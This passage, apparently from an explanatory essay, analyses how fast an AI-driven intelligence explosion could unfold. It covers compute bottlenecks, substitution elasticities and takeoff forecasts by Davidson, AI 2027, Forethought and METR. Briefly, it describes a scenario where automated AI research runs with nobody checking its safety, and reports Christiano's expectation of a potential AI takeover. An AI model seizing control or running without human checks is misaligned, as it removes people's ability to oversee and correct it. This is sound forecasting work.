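Some of Naam's evidence also concerns the present human share more than r. OpenAI's models completed research tasks without help 80 percent of the time only when a person would need about 15 minutes or less. Naam would have expected about four hours, based on benchmarks. This gap suggests that full automation is further away than benchmarks imply, but it doesn't show how fast research would go afterwards.

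Naam also argues, correctly, that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research, but estimates of r already include them. His evidence on parallel work is a stronger objection. He notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured research labour well and experiments measured progress well, λ would be only about 0.1. Neither measure is that good, because a shortage of chips also limits the number of experiments, and agents may use many of their tokens for other work.

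In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam objects that models of an explosion overstate how much extra researchers help. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. But in the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents often brings diminishing returns on harder problems. In some, each tenfold increase in agents helps less than the one before. Returns that weak couldn't sustain the loop if each doubling of efficiency took a fixed percentage more research than the last.

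In 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, with about 10,000 agents working at once for 88 hours. Naam argues that this doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed, which Trammell's proposed experiment could measure.

A low λ doesn't necessarily mean a low r. Researchers estimate r from growth in efficiency and research effort, so the estimates already reflect any duplication of work among human researchers. Naam's objection matters if an extra AI agent adds less than an extra human researcher did. Suppose r was 1.2 for human research and λ was 0.7, which puts β at about 0.58. If λ fell to 0.5 for AI agents, r would fall to 0.86 and the acceleration would fade. With the same starting λ but an r of 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the acceleration would continue unless λ fell below 0.37. Running faster AI researchers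 instead of more of them would also avoid much of the duplication.

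## What happens when compute runs short

Even very fast AI researchers have to wait for their experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and its staff come up with 150 ideas worth testing each week. If it replaces the staff with AI that comes up with 100,000, it can still run only 100 experiments. Progress speeds up only if the AI chooses better experiments or learns more from each one.

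Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect that gain to run out. Tom Davidson sets out their case and then argues against it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptics argue that once AI has made experiments as informative as they can be, research can go no faster on the same chips. Progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. If they are right, the human share affects the speed of research only until chips become the tighter limit.

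Experiments take a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists usually describe the trade-off between labour and compute with this formula:

research effort = [γ × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

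L is research labour, human or AI, and E is experiment compute, both relative to today's level. The weight γ reflects how much research depends on compute today. Here σ measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute, whereas earlier it measured how easily one research task can replace another.

If σ is below 1 and a company adds labour without adding chips, research can't go faster than

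ceiling = γ^(−σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times today's speed at σ = 0.5, 4 times at σ = 0.67 and 32 times at σ = 0.83. The next table shows how quickly research approaches the ceiling as labour grows.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
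| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour makes a laboratory's research 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour would make it at most twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the laboratory could have that tenfold increase once AI did 90 percent of the work. Automating the last 10 percent would then add little, so research would not suddenly speed up near full automation. At σ = 1, automating the last 10 percent could still speed up research a great deal.

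The table also assumes that running AI researchers doesn't take chips away from experiments. If a company had to use half of its experiment chips to run the AI researchers, every ceiling would halve, and at σ = 0.5 the company would gain nothing.

Whitfill and Wu work out how σ determines whether acceleration can sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, only have to exceed 1, as in the simpler models. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. The central estimates of r for language models given earlier were 1.07 and 1.89, although both ranges extend above 2. If σ is below 1, acceleration continues only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

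### What four companies' budgets suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from what AI companies bought. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should use much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of staff, pay, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When staff became 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6 percent more research compute per employee. This makes σ about 2.6, so labour could easily replace compute and there would be no ceiling.

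They then repeated the calculation assuming that experiments have to keep up with the size of the largest models. Instead of compute, they used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

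The results differ because compute got cheaper while experiments of near-frontier size got more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the largest models take 100 times as much compute to train. An experiment with 1 percent of the largest model's compute then costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If raw compute is what matters, they bought more because it was cheap, which suggests that it replaced labour well. If near-frontier experiments are what matter, companies spent more on them despite the higher price, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

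The contrast holds in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. With DeepMind alone, which has the best data on pay, the two estimates are 2.3 and about 0. However, another way of calculating the price of compute lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call their checks qualitatively similar, but speed has a ceiling when the estimate is below 1. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times today's speed.

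The data on research compute are the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. But the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments that year implies that experiments used nine times as much as training. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, σ wouldn't be affected, but it would be if the true ratio changed over the decade. The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

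Still, dismissing the second estimate for that reason would be a mistake. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ greatly.

### Better ways to measure it

More than a year later, Cunningham and colleagues still call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so companies could use AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

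The survey might not narrow down σ much. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would make research 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.47 times as fast if σ is 2.6. Few managers could judge a difference that small. With 100 times the researchers, research would be 2 times as fast in the first case and 35 times in the second, but no manager has seen such a large increase. An experiment with AI labour could test one.

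METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on inference and experiments. The experiments were small, so the agents probably ran out of good ideas before a shortage of chips became the main problem. The agents' results come from a single run, so a better setup might have got further.

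### Davidson's replies

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these estimates imply a ceiling of between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that an explosion would soon fizzle out. Forethought puts the ceiling for that value at about 6 times today's speed. Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

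He doubts that the economic estimates apply to AI research. They often come from settings where labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

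The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has too few machines for them, but over the years it can reorganise its work to use them better. AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise theirs in days or weeks. They could also concentrate on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around a model.

Davidson's most important point may be that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments would then both grow as software improved, so even a σ of 0.5 wouldn't impose a ceiling.

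This fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful. Better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, so an experiment that must use 1 percent of those models' training compute needs as much compute as before. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require such experiments, but it is weaker for individual companies, which may have increased their compute for experiments along with the size of their training runs.

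He also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. At σ = 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about five or six times as fast, even though they could stop hopeless experiments early, design smaller ones and optimise every part of the system. But some people in the field expect gains not much bigger. The five interviewees, who imagined 900 times as much labour, expected progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast. With equal weights and no duplicated work, those answers correspond to values of σ from 0.5 to about 0.93, which covers most of the disputed range.

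Davidson concludes that chips probably won't hold back the early stages of an explosion, though they could later. The table above only partly supports this. With 100 times the labour, research goes 6 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 10 times as fast at σ = 1, but with 1,000 times the labour, it goes three times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

### Does the formula fit the history of AI?

In a comment on Davidson's post, Ryan Greenblatt went further and questioned whether the formula makes sense at low values of σ. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, companies should by now have so many chips per researcher that more chips would hardly help. They should also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they compete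 fiercely for it.

Greenblatt also objected that the formula gives absurd answers from a different starting point. If a company had all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, someone there could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times as fast as that researcher. But real companies, with ordinary human staff, are surely much faster than that.

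Davidson accepted that the history is evidence against a low σ for raw compute. He thought it was weaker evidence if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less than the amount of compute. On the starting point, he replied that Bob's company would have no use for more chips, since Bob couldn't use the ones he had. Real companies want both more chips and more top researchers, so neither can be the only bottleneck today.

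This reply justifies using roughly equal weights for today's companies, but it doesn't explain why extra labour should stop helping soon after the level they happen to have reached. Greenblatt suggested that this could happen if, at some point, more thought can't improve the design of experiments, even though laboratories can always make progress by running bigger ones. He considered this somewhat plausible but remained sceptical of a ceiling as low as ten times.

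### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Near-frontier experiments matter more if small ones give misleading results. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) discusses evidence that small experiments can mislead. One study compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, an LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much compute. To match a transformer trained with 30 times as many operations, it would have needed 26 times as much as that transformer.

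If a gain kept growing at that rate, a test with a thousandth of the final run's compute would show only about an eighteenth of it. A change that made the final run ten times as efficient would look harmful in the test, and an AI that had only enough compute for small experiments would reject it. Small experiments also overstate some gains. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

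The scale of training affects software progress even when no experiments are needed. Extrapolated to 10^23 training operations, the efficiency gain in the study exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of what looks like steady software progress may therefore come from using old ideas at larger scales, where they improve efficiency more. That part of the progress would stop if training compute stopped growing.

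Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute is 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company trains with more compute.

The evidence for this is limited. The study used at most 10^18 operations, so its figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Developers may also have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep adding chips. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, as university laboratories do to some extent. Ho adds that better data may explain much of the progress and may depend less on scale. Models improved in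 the year before he wrote even though training compute didn't grow much.

Ho thinks compute bottlenecks are strong but don't rule out an explosion. He gives about a 15 percent chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute increases 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Their estimates are closer than their arguments suggest, and both think software alone probably won't improve AI that much in a year.

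*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR tentatively found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, including in compute for experiments and training. This weakly supports a high σ. But Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied, so the finding provides little evidence about a company whose compute stays fixed.

### If companies already use all their compute well

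*Compute saturation* can mean that companies already use their compute so fully that extra labour adds little, or that the stock of compute is no longer growing fast. These two conditions affect takeoff differently.

If extra labour adds little, automating the last human tasks gives research effort a one-off boost to its ceiling. After that, research effort grows only as fast as the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

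The boost to speed also fades, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The next table shows how software efficiency would grow if unlimited AI labour arrived overnight. It assumes equal weights, no duplicated work, an r of 1 and experiment compute that keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. Without automation, research effort and efficiency would both have grown 3.3-fold a year too.

| σ | Highest boost to research effort | Efficiency gain in the first year | In the second year | Eventual lead over no automation |
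|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 5.6-fold | 3.7-fold | 7 months |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 10-fold | 4.0-fold | 14 months |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 75-fold | 4.3-fold | 35 months |

At σ = 0.83, the first year brings as much software progress as three and a half ordinary years. If AI were already close to being far superhuman by then, this could be enough for a hard takeoff. If it still had ten ordinary years of progress to go, most of the rise would happen at the pace of chip production. In reality, AI labour would arrive more gradually, so less of the boost would come in the first year.

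### If compute stops growing

If compute stopped growing, the human share would also shrink more slowly. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of time-horizon growth to software. If only that part continued, the horizon would double about every 285 days (131/0.46) instead of every 131. The human-only share would then take about two years to fall from 50 to 5 percent, rather than 11 months.

The software share is uncertain. Tadepalli's range of 31 to 71 percent gives from 15 months to almost three years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes software accounts for half of recent AI progress, which would give 22 months.

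The calculation also assumes that software keeps improving at its old pace without more chips for experiments or training. The 46 percent comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which also contains a much more pessimistic model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress too, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If compute stops growing in that model, time horizons stop growing and the human-only share stops shrinking.

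The next table shows how long the human-only share would take to fall from 50 to 5 percent under each assumption. "Half as fast" means compute takes twice as long to double.

| Growth of compute | If software progress doesn't depend on it | If software progress is proportional to it |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as since 2023 | 11 months | 11 months |
| Half as fast | 15 months | 22 months |
| None | 24 months | Never |

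The true figures probably lie between the two columns. Experiments and scale both contribute to software progress, but some improvements, such as better data, may need little additional compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute. In that case, AI reaches a one-month time horizon seven years later than in a simple extrapolation, measured at 80 percent reliability.

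Neither column includes feedback from automated research. The pessimistic model assumes a software intelligence explosion can't happen, so it can't show whether feedback would make up for missing chips. In the other column, if AI made software progress twice as fast, that would almost cancel out the loss of compute growth. The time horizon would double every 142 days even without new chips, and the fall from 50 to 5 percent would take about a year. The recent doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that this would happen without new chips, because the company was adding them.

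All these figures rely on METR's tidy tasks and on Tadepalli's assumption about how common long tasks are, so they are better for comparing scenarios than for predicting dates.

### How long compute can keep growing

Companies are still spending much more on compute each year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). They plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, or 1.8 times the 2025 total, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Computing capacity can grow faster than spending because newer chips do more per dollar.

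Spending can't grow that fast for long. If it kept growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, the four companies would spend about $7.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that AI companies "run out of GDP". To postpone this limit, AI would have to make the economy grow much faster. More capable AI could also bring in more revenue to pay for chips. But AI companies still depend largely on outside investors, so a loss of confidence could slow the growth of compute well before the size of the economy limited it.

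Borrowing makes a slowdown of this kind more likely. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England had warned this borrowing adds to financial risk. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). Five companies made those $3 trillion in commitments, which include leases of up to 30 years. The commitments suggest that construction will continue for some time, but they also leave the companies with large bills if revenue disappoints.

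Electricity and local opposition may be limits too. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. The cancelled projects equal about a ninth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have probably not slowed total spending much yet.

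Compute would keep growing for a while even if companies stopped increasing their purchases. When capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, companies add 2.3 times what they had at the start. If they added the same amount in each of the next three years and retired nothing, capacity would grow 1.7-fold, then 1.4-fold, then 1.3-fold. This gradual slowdown seems more likely than a sudden halt, unless there is a financial crisis or a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

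The effect on takeoff depends on when the slowdown comes. If the human-only share is 50 percent now and falls as fast as Tadepalli estimates, it would be about 4 percent after one more year of growth at the recent pace and about 0.3 percent after two. A slowdown that began in 2027 could then keep people in the process noticeably longer. By 2029, AI would already have taken over nearly all the work, so a slowdown that began then would mainly affect how fast AI systems could test their ideas.

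## Forecasts of how long takeoff would take

Several forecasters have estimated how long takeoff would last, taking into account the shrinking human share of research, the feedback loop and the supply of chips. Their estimates range from a few months to more than ten years. Much of the spread arises because some start counting while people still do most of the research, and others only once AI has replaced every researcher.

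### Starting while people do most of the work

Tom Davidson's 2023 model defines takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, so the share that only humans can do falls from 80 percent to zero during takeoff. Compute keeps growing throughout because companies spend more on chips and chip research as AI becomes more useful. Davidson's median estimate for takeoff was about three years. In his simulations, AI's help with its own development shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, so without that help it would have taken seven or eight years.

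He also gave probabilities for the time from 20 to 100 percent of AI R&D tasks, and for a case where human-level AI needs much less training than he expected (10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms, instead of 10^36).

| Takeoff takes less than | Economy's tasks | AI R&D tasks | Economy's tasks, with much less training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
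| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The first two columns describe the same expected future but start counting at different points. Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development. Counting from when AI can do a fifth of AI research includes some of the slower period before that, which alone cuts the probability of a takeoff in under a year from 25 to 10 percent. Takeoff is faster in the last column, probably because companies that need less compute can still increase the share of the world's chips they use for training.

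Part of the 25 percent probability that Davidson gave to a takeoff of under one year comes from the possibility of sudden jumps in progress. Assuming no jumps, he gave about 15 percent to a takeoff of under one year and 60 percent to one of under five years.

Davidson's median of three years covers the time until AI can match people at everything, which is about where a hard or soft takeoff, as usually defined, begins. His best guess was that AI would then reach superintelligence in less than a year, mainly because so much AI labour would be available for research. He therefore expected a soft approach to human level, probably followed by a hard takeoff. He also thought companies would need around ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of the economy's tasks to more than 95 percent, if the AI did what its developers intended, so the same events could look even softer in economic statistics.

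### Starting when AI does the coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for AI 2027 starts later, when AI can do all the coding but people still choose the experiments. For each step between milestones, they estimated how long people alone would need and divided that time by the speed-up from AI, which grows along the way. For example, ten years of human work takes six months at an average speed-up of 20. With no growth in compute, their median forecast is about a year to superintelligence, which is on the border between hard and soft takeoff.

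Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The period after human level is clearly a hard takeoff.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. These dates are for the start of the takeoff, and its length is a separate forecast. The start date has since moved both earlier and later, and the length has been revised separately.

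The largest revision to the forecast length of takeoff came in December 2025, with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*. It starts from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and includes both growth in compute and the chips needed for experiments. AI must then match the best human researcher's taste before it can improve itself without people. It reaches superintelligence when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

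Takeoffs are slower in the new model mainly because AI's research taste improves more slowly. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if better taste were the only source of progress after full automation. Still, the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations, and growing compute speeds up takeoff in all of them. The model gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median.

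With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of a takeoff in under one year and a 43 percent chance of one in under three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent because the model leaves out automated chip production and because a company with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips. He still thought a soft takeoff, measured from the automated coder, was more likely.

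Other revisions followed in 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than over the course of 2027. By July the estimate was 75 percent.
- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were growing faster than expected.
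- In the summer, the group added the time needed to train a new model before it can benefit from new algorithms. This made very short takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave a quarter of his simulations a minimum length of six months, to allow for slow steps that nobody had thought of.

An earlier start might also mean a shorter takeoff. In the December model, 17 percent of all simulations have doublings that shrink at least as fast as in AI 2027, compared with 35 percent of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The conditions that make AI good at coding early also tend to make it improve quickly later. Kokotajlo doubts that the link is that simple, because if a superhuman coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated so many chips that the takeoff could be extremely fast.

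### Starting when AI has replaced every researcher

In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote a paper for Forethought on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be. Their scenario starts once 30 fast AI copies have replaced each researcher, the same case that Forethought's five interviewees imagined. From then on, people take no part in the research, and nobody pauses it to work out what the AI is doing or whether it is safe. The stock of chips stays fixed.

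The simulated pace of research depends on three quantities. The first is the initial speed-up from full automation, which makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The second is the returns to research, r, which determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. They put r at 1.2 in the median case, and it declines as software approaches its limits. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches those limits. They put this at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, a range they call a massive uncertainty.

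Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would fit at least three years of progress into one year, and a 40 percent chance that it would fit them into four months. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, from software and compute together. For ten years of progress, the chances are 20 and 10 percent. Fitting thirty years of progress into one seems out of reach without a new paradigm.

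The initial speed-up accounts for much of these results. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed that fast, a year would bring eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so this would count as four years of overall progress. The feedback loop would only have to keep the pace from falling much. The loop matters far more for the ten-year result, which requires software to progress 20 times as fast on average.

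The model assumes that labour can substitute for experiment compute without limit. If compute limited software progress to twice its old speed, each year would bring two years' worth of software progress, which amounts to one year's worth of overall progress. Full automation would then only make up for the missing growth in compute.

Whether the central result is a hard takeoff depends on how much progress it takes to reach "far superhuman" AI. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and Forethought expects the same amount of progress, starting from AI that matches top experts in research, to produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad domains. The takeoff is probably hard if such AI counts as far superhuman, but a hard takeoff from software alone is unlikely if reaching that level takes ten years of progress.

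Chan and colleagues also start at full automation, but they calculate how quickly the pace of progress would rise. With r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck, it would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The pace rises more slowly than in some of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, though a great deal of progress would still happen during that year and a half.

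### Asking forecasters about speed

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study that avoids having to choose when takeoff starts. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked 18 people how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20 percent among the eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 8 percent among the ten "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records on general questions.

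Participants then assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 percent. So the two groups had disagreed mostly about whether AI would get that good, and much less about what would follow. Assuming better scores on day-long research tasks changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

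Eighteen people are a small sample, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Six years of progress in two years could be part of a soft takeoff or the beginning of a hard one, so the event would be weak evidence for either.

The last qualifying window begins in January 2027. The pace must average three times the old one, so twice the old pace in 2027 and four times in 2028 would be enough. METR has since judged that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. METR used a later baseline and a different measure, but the threshold now looks closer than it did to most participants in 2025.

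### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's judgement on Anthropic led several forecasters to revise their estimates within two weeks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. The update puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

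All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers obsolete, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the probability of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their methods give dates more than a year apart. The median arrival date is February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of just 1.2 in May 2026. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

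Most of these forecasts give a date for the end of human research, but they also imply how long takeoff would take. If AI became able to do a fifth of AI research in about August 2026, when Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research, then a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would mean that AI went from being able to do a fifth of the research to all of it in 5 to 17 months. In 2023, Davidson estimated a 10 percent chance that this would take less than a year and a 30 percent chance that it would take less than three. The comparison is loose, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and because AI may have been able to do a fifth of the research before people let it do that much.

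A deliberately naive extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives an even shorter takeoff, with superintelligence arriving within a year if the acceleration compounds. By Greenblatt's formula, described earlier, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour, but Cotra, who works at METR, puts the figure much higher. The doubling had to come from algorithms alone, so they had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, this takes four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten times after months of using up the easier ideas. A figure of ten would mean that AI is already contributing an enormous amount, which supports an early end to human research. It would also mean that ten times the labour produced only a doubling, which weakens the case for a fast takeoff afterwards.

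Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating after it. Anthropic's record shows that better models add more research labour than he had thought. It is also evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. But it can't show whether a shortage of chips would cap research at several times today's pace, since research hasn't got that fast yet. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

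Others disagree about when takeoff would start. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. The same post reports that Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, expects very rapid progress very soon and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Naam's evidence that AI performs worse in real work than on benchmarks also suggests that human research would end later, which would make the period before that point a larger part of the takeoff.

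### The same history on two clocks

The next table compares the main forecasts. "Hard" here means that the measured stretch takes less than a year.

| Forecast | Starts when AI can do | Human part | Compute | Result | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of the economy's tasks | Falls from 80% to 0 | Grows | Median of 3 years to human level | Soft |
| AI 2027, 2025 | All coding | Falls from all non-coding work to 0 | Fixed | Median of about 1 year to superintelligence | Borderline |
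| Lifland, December 2025 | All coding | Falls from all non-coding work to 0 | Grows | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Probably soft |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | All AI research | None | Fixed | 60% for 3 years of progress in 1 | Probably hard, if 3 years is enough |
| METR's pilot, 2025 | No set level | Not specified | Can grow | 8% to 20% for 6 years of progress in 2 | Could be either |

An equation from Ord's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions helps to explain the pattern. Ord doesn't forecast a length, but he shows how to calculate the time needed to reach any level of capability, A, when the speed of improvement at each level is f(A):

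time taken = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to the final level

With a finite end point, this gives the length of a takeoff. Slow stretches contribute the most time, so when progress accelerates, the choice of starting level matters much more than the choice of final level. Suppose capability has to double ten times, the first doubling takes six months, and each one takes 0.7 times as long as the last. The whole rise takes about 19 months. Starting the count three doublings later reduces that to about six months, while ending it three doublings earlier reduces it only to about 18.

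This can change the label, as a hypothetical timeline shows. Progress is measured in years at the old pace, and the average speeds for the first three stages are within the limits that Amdahl's law sets for each human-only share.

| Human-only share of AI research | Progress made | Average speed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 80% to 50% | 2.4 years | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Falls from 50% to 20% | 3 years | 3 times | 12 months |
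| Falls from 20% to 0 | 3 years | 6 times | 6 months |
| Stays at 0 until AI is far superhuman | 6 years | 12 times | 6 months |

Forecasters can agree on every date in the table and still disagree about how long this takeoff lasts, because they start counting at different points. Counting from when AI can do a fifth of the research, it lasts three and a half years, a soft takeoff that gives people plenty of time to watch the intermediate stages. It lasts one year if the count starts when people are needed for only a fifth of the work. Counting from full automation, it lasts six months and is a hard takeoff.

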